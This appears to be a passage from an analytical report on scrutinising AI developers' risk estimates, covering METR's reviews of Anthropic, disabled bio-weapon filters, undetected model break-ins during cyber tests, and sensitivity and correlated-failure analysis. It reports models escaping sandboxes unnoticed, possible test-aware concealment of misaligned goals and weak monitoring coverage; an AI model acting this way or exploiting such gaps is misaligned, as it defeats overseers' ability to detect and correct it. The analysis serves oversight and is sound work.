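The better evidence for independent offices comes from comparing countries. In *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, Frankel and Schreger (2013) compared government forecasts with private ones in 31 countries and found that the governments were generally more over-optimistic. Euro area governments had a particular reason to be, because EU rules capped deficits at 3% of GDP. From 1999 to 2007 they avoided forecasting deficits above the cap and were often wrong, while private forecasters did not share this bias. Frankel and Schreger also found that when an official forecast was especially optimistic relative to private ones, it was more likely to prove too optimistic. So an official figure that is much more optimistic than outside ones is evidence of bias even before the actual result is known.

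*Over-optimistic Official Forecasts in the Eurozone and Fiscal Rules* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) found that an independent fiscal institution producing budget forecasts reduced the optimism of governments that were over the deficit cap. Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues later reported that fiscal councils in the EU were associated with more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts. Neither study was an experiment. Countries choose whether to have a council, and a government that is already careful may be more willing to create one, so the correlations probably overstate the effect somewhat.

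Finance ministries' forecasts were most biased when the forecasts had consequences. If AI developers behave the same way, their risk figures will be least reliable just below a risk threshold, where a slightly higher figure would delay a release.

### What an AI office could be scored on

Budget offices can check their forecasts against an outturn every year. Waiting for outturns on AI catastrophes would be unacceptable, and it would also take too long to show whose estimate was better. Suppose a developer puts the risk at 0.1% a year, as in the invented misuse model, and a scoring office puts it at 1%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99% on the first figure and 90% on the second, so such a decade would favor the developer's figure by only 1.09 to 1. Favoring it by 20 to 1 would take about 330 years without a catastrophe (the solution of e^(0.009t) = 20), and no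 AI model will stay in use that long.

Individual risk factors are much easier to test than the final figure. The developer puts an attacker's chance of getting past the safeguards at 0.02. Suppose the office puts it at 0.06 and recruits 200 testers with skills and resources like those of real attackers. The developer would then expect 4 of them to succeed, and the office would expect 12. If 12 succeed, that result is about 200 times as likely under the office's estimate as under the developer's, provided that the testers work independently. One such test would provide more evidence about this factor than centuries without an incident would provide about the final figure.

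AI has no equivalent of an independent budget office, so this design is only a sketch. The office would publish its predictions before the results were known, and could be scored on several kinds of prediction.

| Prediction | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Share of testers who get past the next model's safeguards in a fixed time | A test that the office commissions |
| The next model's score on a named test of dangerous skills | The result at release |
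| Share of planted harmful actions that the company's monitoring catches | A test every quarter |
| Chance that a required safeguard stays off on some platform for over a week | Inspection of the company's logs |
| Number of confirmed serious misuse cases in a year | An incident register with fixed definitions |

The fourth prediction covers lapses like the one in Anthropic's biological weapons filters. The fifth is the weakest, because a company that looks harder for misuse will find more of it.

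A good score on these predictions would still leave part of the risk figure unchecked. In the invented model, the last two factors, completing the work and causing a catastrophe, multiply to 0.0025. Harmless substitute tasks could provide some evidence on the first, but nobody can test the second. An office with an excellent record on safeguards could be wrong about the rest by a factor of ten, so it should state which factors its record covers.

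### What the office would publish

For each major model, the office would publish a figure with a range, and specify the harm, period and systems covered. It would give each factor's value and the evidence for it, and explain any differences from the developer's figure and from its own previous one. It would measure the risk against at least two baselines, one with rivals' models and one without, so that no company could choose the more convenient one. Like CBO with a bill, it would assess safeguards as they stood and ignore those a developer had only promised. Once a year it would score all its past predictions. If a company had changed its safeguards in the meantime, the office would report the error both with and without that change, as CBO did for tariffs, so that it could not blame every miss on such changes.

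The office would need protections like those of the budget offices, with a fixed term for its head, funding that neither the companies nor a single minister controls, and the power to start an assessment without an invitation. It would also need a new kind of law to give it access to information. CBO and the OBR have rights to information from government bodies, whereas most of what an AI office needs belongs to private companies. Protecting trade secrets would justify redacting some of the evidence, but not letting the companies veto the figure.

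Making releases depend mechanically on the office's figure would also be a mistake. In *headroom on the headroom* (2026), the blogger Dan Davies argues that because Britain ties its fiscal rule to a five-year forecast, policy swings with random forecast errors and public investment suffers. The Treasury Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, blames chancellors for leaving themselves very small margins. Both could be right, and Elmendorf's suggestion to build a buffer into the rule would help in either case. An AI risk figure is far less certain than a budget forecast, so a developer or regulator who tied releases to one would need a far wider buffer.

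## Reviewing a developer's case for optimistic assumptions

A reviewer without a budget office's legal powers can still search a developer's written argument for assumptions nobody has checked. An assumption is optimistic if the stated risk would be higher without it. Developers state some assumptions, for example that the model can't yet replace a junior researcher. They leave out others that seem too obvious to write down, for example that a safety filter is switched on.

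### The procedure

1. List the claims that the conclusion needs, and leave out any that could fail without affecting it.
2. Write down what each claim takes for granted.
3. For each assumption, ask what evidence would look different if it were false. If the answer is "nothing", the evidence does not support the assumption, however much of it there is.
4. Grade each flaw by whether it could overturn the conclusion.
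5. Send the flaws to the developer, and record the reply and whether it changed the grade.

Suppose the 0.02 chance of getting past the safeguards in the invented misuse model came from paid testers. Using it for every attacker assumes that nobody can go around the safeguards. The testers tried only the route with safeguards, so their results would be the same even if another route to the AI model had none. The flaw is serious because the chance on a route without safeguards is 1, fifty times the developer's value.

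The first three steps adapt the *key-assumptions check* from intelligence analysis. The CIA's *Tradecraft Primer* (2009) tells analysts to write down their current judgement, list every stated and unstated premise behind it, challenge each one, and keep those that must be true for the judgement to hold. They then ask what information would undermine each remaining premise. One of its examples is the search for the Washington-area sniper in 2002. Many people assumed the sniper was a lone white man in a white van, but the attackers were two Black men in a blue car.

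The last two steps follow METR's practice in its reviews of Anthropic. METR calls an issue "minor" if it is very unlikely to change the developer's key conclusion, "significant" if it adds meaningful uncertainty without affecting that conclusion, and "critical" if it would probably affect the conclusion. In the same 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to identify which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if the evidence were wrong. A developer that did this would save the reviewer most of the work in the first step.

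### Experiments on structured criticism

Few experiments have tested the key-assumptions check on its own, so the evidence comes from related methods. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people general-knowledge questions and how sure they were of their answers. People who first wrote down a reason they might be wrong gave somewhat more realistic probabilities, but writing down supporting reasons did not help.

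A more elaborate technique, "analysis of competing hypotheses", did worse. Analysts using it fill in a grid that scores each piece of evidence against every hypothesis. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts newly trained in this technique with colleagues who used no particular method, and found the trained group slightly less accurate. Simple arithmetic cut the average error by 61%, by making each analyst's probabilities add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts. So it seems unwise to expect a checklist alone to produce a better probability. A checklist is more useful for finding gaps, which someone then has to fill with evidence.

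In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of business students solve a case. Groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations, from better assumptions, than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with their decisions. But in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that people came up with more and better solutions when they faced someone who really disagreed than when they faced someone playing the part. Both experiments used short tasks and judged the quality of ideas, so they don't measure how much a critic improves a risk estimate. They do suggest choosing reviewers who already doubt the developer's case over staff who have to pretend to.

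Anthropic has also tried an AI critic. According to The Next Web, the company gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether the draft of the August 2026 report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After 24 minutes, the model called the draft largely faithful but objected that one section was too reassuring, because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. It also said Anthropic could have published an abstracted account of an incident it had redacted in full. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, said some would have been worth addressing with more time, and published anyway. Readers at least know how Anthropic replied, but a critic that the developer trained is a poor substitute for an outsider, especially when the subject is whether the developer's models can be trusted.

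### METR's review of the automated-research section

This section of Anthropic's February report covers the threat that AI could speed up research so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries, or lets AI systems with dangerous goals cause enormous harm. Anthropic graded this threat "very low". It argued that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was far from able to automate all AI research work, and that this was enough to consider the risk low.

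By then the ordinary tests could no longer support the argument. Anthropic reported that the model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal research suite. On another it scored 0.613. Had it scored below 0.6, the company would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also tracked whether progress was accelerating and thought it had been fairly steady, but with low confidence. So the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether better tooling could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of them believed it met the threshold.

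The table applies the procedure to the claims METR questioned. The grades are METR's, but the answers about evidence partly extend its reasoning.

| Claim | Assumption | Would the evidence look different if the assumption were false? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to replace an entry-level researcher soon | An answer of "under 50%" means "very unlikely" | No. Sixteen people who all thought 40% would give the same answers | Significant |
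| Staff opinion can establish this | Staff can judge what the model would do with better tools | Hardly. Good and bad judges fill in the same form | Significant |
| AI research gives early warning for other fields | Dangerous automation will not come first in, say, biology | No. The evidence covers only AI research | Significant |
| Without full automation, the risk is low | Partial automation cannot greatly speed up progress | Perhaps. The same staff put their productivity gain at a median of 100% | Significant |

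The first flaw is that the lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so even a unanimous result was consistent with any probability below 50%. That range includes 40%, which nobody would call a "very low" chance of a dangerous capability. METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

METR had its own experience with the second point. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced software developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had actually made them 19% slower. Those developers overrated AI, whereas the concern with Anthropic's survey is that staff underrated it. The trial therefore shows that people are bad at this kind of judgement, but not which way the survey was wrong.

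Five of the 16 respondents initially chose something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they either had been forecasting a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up with the 11 whose answers pointed to low risk, though some of them might also have misread the threshold. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It graded the issue minor. That may be too lenient, because re-examining only the unwelcome answers will tend to push the result in one direction even if nobody is pressured.

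One of the five never directly answered the question, even in the follow-up, and Anthropic counted this person among those who thought the model fell short. An accurate summary would have reported 15 answers of "under 50%", some given only after a follow-up, and one missing answer. METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review. It dropped the issue from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text, and it recommends that readers use the original.

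METR also thought that the form's wording could have influenced staff's answers. The form began by describing the survey as one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a stricter level of protection, and the crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR rated the wording and the small sample as minor issues.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field. With only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed. METR's scale can mislead readers here, because a "significant" issue by definition does not overturn the key conclusion. The conclusion held because METR had other evidence, but a reader who sees no critical issues could easily assume that the developer's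 argument supported it. Two grades would be clearer, one for whether the flaw overturns the conclusion on the developer's evidence alone and one for whether it does so given all the known evidence.

Flaws in a developer's reasoning matter even when its conclusion is correct, because a developer that uses the same method for its next model will repeat them, and that model may be able to do what the last one couldn't. Anthropic itself expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous.

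### The sabotage review

METR had already criticized the same survey in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but doubted that a small survey of employees would reliably catch new dangerous capabilities. It wanted falsifiable predictions of which long tasks the model could complete.

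METR's other main objection concerned *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic's alignment assessment used many artificial scenarios and found no sign of coherent dangerous goals. A model with such goals might produce the same result by behaving well whenever it recognized a test. METR was therefore "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from the assessment. METR also pointed to minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, which made it suspect that there was more.

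Anthropic's private replies changed some of METR's grades. METR had originally said that Anthropic gave too little information on whether its training tasks rewarded power-seeking, and graded this as a significant issue. Anthropic then shared more results from an automated scan of the tasks, and METR lowered the grade to minor. The scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, but staff had checked that these did not look more worrying than the rest.

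METR was also concerned about the model's high score on a test of completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic replied that the test had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This slightly reduced METR's concern about the model, but slightly increased its expectation that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. A reviewer who recorded only "issue addressed" would have omitted the second effect.

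Revisions during a review can also leave the published record showing fewer problems than the reviewers found. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. Some of the final 12 were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original issues. Publishing both versions, as METR did in 2026, lets readers see how strong the developer's case was before anyone criticized it.

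### Chemical and biological risk

METR did not review the chemical and biological sections of the February report. In these areas, outside reviewers have questioned the tests' assumptions more than their results. One common assumption is that building a weapon requires *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn at the bench and can't get from text. If so, a chatbot trained on the literature adds little danger. Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge this in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They argue that assessments which rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. His success shows that the barrier can be overcome, but not how often it stops people, and growing a virus takes different skills from making explosives. In the invented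 misuse model, the 0.05 chance of completing the work depends heavily on this assumption, so a reviewer should want better evidence for it than either side's examples.

Another assumption is that exam-style questions measure the ability to help an attacker. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These were also the only evaluations whose results outsiders could clearly interpret, because the developers gave too little information about the others. But a trial in which people draft an actual plan is closer to the real danger than a set of questions.

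Anthropic ran such a trial, and its February report gives enough detail to check one claim. Participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, and those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 42%, give or take 11 points. Anthropic's threshold for stronger protections was 2.8 times the internet group's score. Even at the top of its range, the Sonnet 4 group's score is only about 2.1 times as high, so the uncertainty does not change the case for leaving that model under weaker protections. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, give or take 13 points, which is 2.5 times the internet group's score in the middle of the range and 3.0 times at the top. That range includes the threshold, and Anthropic did apply the stronger protections to Opus 4. Both calculations depend on a good written plan being a fair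 measure of how close someone is to a weapon.

The evidence is thinner for novel weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it concluded that the model could not replace the scarce expertise that a well-resourced team would need. Outside reviewers who had only the public evidence agreed that this was likely, but the conclusion depended largely on the opinions of a few experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. One automated test compared the model with human specialists at designing RNA sequences. The specialists had two to three hours, which would cost several hundred dollars, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens of text, which would cost about $50 at the price of a similar Anthropic model. If more computing would have raised the model's score, the test understated what a determined team could get out of it. Anthropic could check this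 by plotting the score against the computing budget.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has reviewed one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Its review describes a workable minimum for this subject, in which an outside assessor sees all the non-public data behind a conclusion, gets answers to follow-up questions, and then publishes a view on the risk. This would give the public more than the developer's word without spreading dangerous details. Mythos 5.1 apparently had no such assessment of its chemical and biological risk before release. SecureBio created one of the question sets that developers commonly use, and Anthropic consulted SecureBio when developing its views on the threat. SecureBio is therefore a well-informed critic, but it may share some of the assumptions it would need to challenge.

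A reviewer should also compare the conclusion with the developer's earlier definitions. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's trigger for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report accepts that current models may give relevant attackers significant help but finds that they do not meet the new definition. The change may be reasonable, but it adds the assumption that the main danger comes from AI replacing experts. Mowshowitz considers this a sensible primary scenario but worries about considering only that one.

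### The filters that did not run

Two of Anthropic's assumptions are known to have failed, so reviewers can ask whether this procedure would have caught them. The first was that the filters against biological weapons covered everyone using the models, but for eleven months the filters did not run on the contractor platforms.

According to The Next Web, the cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It switched off blocking and logging, so a search of the logs would have found nothing. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even relatively unskilled attackers. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

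To justify confidence in the filters, the February report cited red-teaming and "bug bounties", which pay outsiders to find ways past them. Both test how well the filters work where they run, and the results would have been just as good if half the traffic had bypassed them. The third step exposes this gap only if someone has listed "the filters run everywhere" as an assumption. A reviewer with only the published report would have had no reason to think of the contractor platforms, because Anthropic had not considered them.

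The best remedy is to ask for a list of every route through which anyone can reach the models, with the number of exchanges on each. The reviewer can then compare these numbers with the number the filters processed, and send a harmless test request through each route that should trigger the filter. The test request would have exposed the gap within minutes of trying the right platform, without any judgement about biology.

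Anthropic's later search for misuse also relied on assumptions. A Claude model screened everything people had sent during the period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which contractors try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

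The red-teaming transcripts deserved more attention. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. An attacker in that role could have passed off questions about weapons as part of the job. If 35 of the 378 transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all 35 about one time in twenty. Reading all 378 would have taken little effort relative to the importance of the answer. Anthropic's view that the gap very probably did no harm is still plausible, partly because most of the conversations were short, but the search supports it less strongly than the phrase "no clearly concerning misuse" suggests.

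### The break-ins that nobody noticed

The second failed assumption was that Anthropic would notice if its models did something dangerous during a test. US congressman Greg Casar (2026), in a letter to the company's chief executive, summarizes Anthropic's account of three incidents in which models reached real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and reviewed 141,006 test runs. By September 9 it had disclosed a fourth incident.

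Most of these runs were presumably uneventful. Mowshowitz says all 141,006 had unintended internet access, but Casar's letter gives that number only as the runs reviewed. Mowshowitz's main point doesn't depend on how many had access. Anthropic's August argument relies on a seriously misaligned model revealing its misalignment at least once, and he asks how sure Anthropic can be that it would notice when that happened.

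A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that all the incidents behind the higher misalignment grade fell in a category of traffic that the company's monitoring sampled at a rate of only 0.2%. If the sampling picked whole runs at random, the chance of including even one of three incidents was about 0.6%. Months without an alert were therefore hardly evidence that models weren't breaking into real systems, because the monitoring results would have looked almost the same if they were.

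Even sampled traffic could go undetected. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, a second round of filtering reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases discarded most of the true alarms. Staff then read around 50 transcripts a week. This may be a sensible use of their time, but a reviewer needs the detection rate of all the stages combined, not just the best one.

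Network logs could have provided a separate check. A sealed test environment should send no traffic outside, so a single unexpected connection would show that the seal had failed, regardless of the model's reasoning. Casar asked whether anyone had collected such logs and who was responsible for reading them, and complained that Anthropic had not answered. Evidence also has to reach someone who understands it. According to his letter, OpenAI acknowledges in its own report that one of its teams saw unauthorized communication by models in late May but that nobody escalated its significance.

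These incidents also bear on METR's reasoning about Opus 4.6. In both of its reviews that spring, METR took some reassurance from the absence of reported problems in public use. This absence is fairly good evidence about automated research, because a model that took over a whole scientific field would be hard to miss. It is weaker evidence about sabotage, because a capable saboteur would try to leave no trace, and the break-ins went unnoticed even though Anthropic found no attempt to conceal them. A reviewer who relies on an absence of reports should therefore say how likely it is that the harm would have been noticed.

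Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, its response to the incidents, reports that the company extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. Because the incidents took place in environments run by other organizations, the company also asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Some internal use is still unmonitored, and partners could fail to keep their commitments without anyone noticing. A reviewer could test both the monitoring and the commitments by staging break-ins in each environment, including the partners', and counting how many come to the attention of a person who acts on them.

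## Measuring how much each assumption moves the figure

After listing the doubtful assumptions, a reviewer needs to work out which of them could change a decision. *Sensitivity analysis* does this by varying a model's inputs and recording how much the result changes. Suppose the reviewer accepts the developer's formula in the invented misuse model but would use different values for three of the four risk factors.

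| Risk factor | Developer | Reviewer | Risk figure if only this value changes | Value that alone gives 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors who try, per year | 20 | 40 | 0.2% | 200 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 0.20 |
| Chance of completing the work | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.2% | 0.50 |
| Chance that the result is catastrophic | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.50 |

With all the reviewer's values, the model gives 40 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.02 expected catastrophes a year. That is a risk of about 2%, compared with the developer's 0.1%.

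### One assumption at a time

The fourth column of the table comes from the simplest method, *one-at-a-time* analysis. The reviewer changes one factor, puts it back, and then changes the next. For a model f with inputs x₁ to xₖ, the effect of moving input i to a new value xᵢ′ is

effect of i = f(x₁, …, xᵢ′, …, xₖ) − f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₖ)

The safeguards assumption has the largest effect here only because the reviewer's value for it is five times the developer's, while the reviewer's values for the other two disputed assumptions are twice the developer's. The model multiplies its factors, so changing any one of them by a given proportion changes the result by the same proportion, and the ranking depends on how wrong each value could be.

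One-at-a-time analysis misses what happens when several values are wrong together. The three single changes add 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 percentage points, which suggests a total of 0.7%, but changing all three together gives 2%. There are eight ways to combine the two sides' values for the three disputed factors. One-at-a-time analysis covers four of them, none above 0.5%. Of the other four, two give 1% and one gives 2%. A regulator with a risk threshold of 1% could therefore conclude that no single disagreement matters, even though the disagreement about the safeguards matters a great deal if the developer is also wrong about either of the other factors.

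Reporting the changes as multipliers (2 × 5 × 2 = 20) instead of percentage points is an easy fix for this model. It stops working once the model involves addition as well as multiplication, for example because some attackers use a second route without safeguards.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, call varying one input at a time perfunctory unless the model is linear. They show that with ten inputs this method leaves more than 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. Of the 280 highly cited papers they reviewed, 34% used it, and they could confirm a linear model in fewer than one paper in ten.

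### Break-even values

The last column reverses the calculation. The reviewer starts from the risk threshold and asks how wrong one factor would have to be to reach it:

break-even value of a factor = threshold ÷ product of the other factors

For the safeguards, the break-even value is 0.01 ÷ (20 × 0.05 × 0.05) = 0.20, ten times the developer's value and twice the reviewer's. With this method, the two sides need to agree only on whether the true value is above or below 0.20. If 12 of 200 realistic testers got past the safeguards, the rate would be about 6%, and both sides could agree that it was well below 0.20.

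However, the break-even value of 0.20 depends on the developer's other three values. With the reviewer's 40 actors and 0.10 for completing the work, the break-even value for the safeguards falls to 0.01 ÷ (40 × 0.10 × 0.05) = 0.05. The same test result of 6% would then put the risk at 1.2%, above the threshold. A break-even value is therefore hard to interpret without the values of the other factors, and a developer that publishes one should also publish the one calculated from its critics' numbers.

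### Variance-based indices

A more thorough method lets every factor vary at once. The analyst gives each factor a probability distribution instead of a single value, draws thousands of random combinations, and runs the model on each. The variance of the results, V(Y), measures how uncertain the risk figure is. *Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician who proposed them, then divide this variance among the factors. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, give the two most useful ones:

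first-order index Sᵢ = V[E(Y | xᵢ)] ÷ V(Y)

total-order index Tᵢ = E[V(Y | all inputs except xᵢ)] ÷ V(Y)

Sᵢ is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of factor i. Tᵢ also includes all of the factor's interactions with other factors. To estimate Tᵢ, the analyst draws two separate sets of random inputs and runs the model on the first. The analyst then replaces only the values of factor i with those from the second set and runs the model again. Tᵢ is half the average squared change in the result, divided by V(Y).

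Suppose each disputed factor in the invented model is equally likely to have the developer's value or the reviewer's, independently of the others.

| Risk factor | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors who try | 14% | 23% |
| Getting past the safeguards | 57% | 70% |
| Completing the work | 14% | 23% |
| Catastrophic result | 0% | 0% |

The first-order indices account for 85% of the variance, and the remaining 15% comes from interactions that one-at-a-time analysis would miss. If there is money for only one more study, it should test the safeguards.

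The zero in the last row is misleading. The chance of a catastrophic result is the one factor that nobody can test, but it contributes no variance because both sides use 0.05. If it were equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09, its first-order index would be 33%, and the index for the safeguards would fall to 23%. The indices therefore depend heavily on the ranges the analyst chooses. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modelers may adjust those ranges until the result looks acceptable, and recommend checking whether anyone has inflated or deflated them.

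Puy and colleagues also note that variance can be a poor measure of uncertainty when results are highly skewed. Multiplying several uncertain factors usually produces this skew, with many small values and a few large ones.

The standard indices also assume that the inputs are independent. If they are, the average risk in the invented model is 0.675% across the eight equally likely combinations. But the developer may have been too optimistic about every factor for the same reason, such as underestimating how capable its AI model is. If there is an equal chance that all the developer's values are right or that all the reviewer's are, the average rises to 1.05%, which is above the 1% threshold even though no factor's range has changed.

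*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that splitting a model into smaller steps allows better sensitivity analysis and shows which steps matter most, but that specifying individual pathways inevitably misses some that an expert's overall judgment might have covered.

Real risk models may also have no dominant factor. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, each with four factors: the number of actors, their attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack. None of the four was the main driver of the extra risk from AI. If catastrophic misuse is similar, a developer's risk figure could pass every test that varies one assumption at a time and still be much too low.

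### Safeguards that fail together

The invented model uses a single value for the chance of getting past the safeguards, but developers usually combine several safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests and running a separate filter over its answers. Suppose each of two safeguards misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second safeguard adds nothing, and 10% get past both.

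Engineers have a simple formula for the cases in between, the *beta-factor model*. It assumes that a share β of each safeguard's failures has a cause common to both, and that the rest are independent. If each safeguard misses a share q of attacks, then

share that both miss = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With β at one fifth, this is 0.02 + 0.0064, or about 2.6%. A β of about 12% is enough to double the 1% that independence would give. If the developer in the invented example had obtained its 0.02 by multiplying two miss rates of about 14%, a β of one fifth would raise the 0.02 to 0.041 and double the final risk figure.

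The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, considers the beta-factor model useful when there is little information about common-cause failures. It can use a more detailed method for its own reactor models because its database has 341 such failures from 1989 to 2021. It advises analysts to run sensitivity calculations when they are uncertain how strongly failures are linked. Someone reviewing an AI developer's risk figures could do the same by treating β as one more disputed factor.

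A developer can replace much of this guesswork with a test. Measuring each safeguard separately gives a 10% miss rate whether or not the failures overlap, so those results can't be used to estimate β. The developer should collect the attacks that beat the first safeguard and try them on the second. If the second misses 10% of these, the failures look independent, and if it misses 26%, about a fifth of each safeguard's failures are common to both. Attackers will adapt by looking for methods that beat both safeguards at once, so the attacks in the test should come from people who were trying to do that.

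The usual argument for assuming that safeguards fail independently is that different people or methods produced them. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar idea in software in 1986 by having 27 programmers write the same missile-launch program separately. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected under independence. The researchers traced many of the joint failures to parts of the specification that were ambiguous or particularly hard.

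Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in groups of three and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. If the failures had been independent, the average for a group of three would have been below one. So a developer can reasonably claim credit for a second safeguard, but usually far less than multiplying the failure rates would imply.

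Failures may overlap even more when the safeguards are AI models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. The questions tested general knowledge, so the result does not give a value of β for safety filters, but it is a reason to doubt that a filter bought from another company will fail independently.

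The error from assuming that safeguards fail independently grows with the number of safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe and judged that the cheapest ones, including training on human or AI ratings, share almost all their failure modes. Their comparison is theoretical, and they call it exploratory.

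*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies. It suggests Bayesian networks, which show how each event's probability changes with the events it depends on, and copulas, functions that link separate probability distributions using a stated pattern of dependence. Both make the assumption about dependence visible, but someone still has to supply the numbers. For two safeguards, the direct test is simpler.

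### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these calculations take the developer's formula as given. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a risk assessment gives only the probability of a catastrophe *if its own argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that a decision-maker needs is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

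In their example, a report puts a risk at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of a flaw.

For the invented misuse model, suppose the risk is 0.1% if the developer's argument holds and 2% if it does not, with a 95% chance that it holds. The total risk is then 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00195, or about 0.2%. Slightly more than half of this comes from the 5% chance that the argument is flawed. If the developer refined its calculation until it gave zero, the total would still be 0.1%, so beyond a certain point, making the argument more reliable is more useful than making its result smaller.

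Serious flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues use retractions of biomedical papers to estimate that more than one in a thousand is seriously flawed, and they regard that as a lower bound because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety analysis for an American particle collider, which put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps, and even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The collider had run for five years before two other researchers noticed that the argument ignored a selection effect, which arises because people can only observe a planet that has survived. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to law and mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰,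 a number no human argument is reliable enough to support.

One objection is that P(X | not A) is arbitrary. Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it. The 2% in the invented example is the reviewer's figure, and both the reviewer and the developer could be wrong. A flaw may also be harmless. The researchers who found the gap in the collider analysis corrected it and arrived at an even lower risk, under one in a trillion per year.

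Leaving out the second term, however, amounts to setting it to zero, which is just as arbitrary and always favors the developer. When a stated probability is extremely small, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument should raise the estimate. This reasoning is strong for a figure of one in a billion but weaker for 0.1%, where the true value could more easily be either higher or lower.

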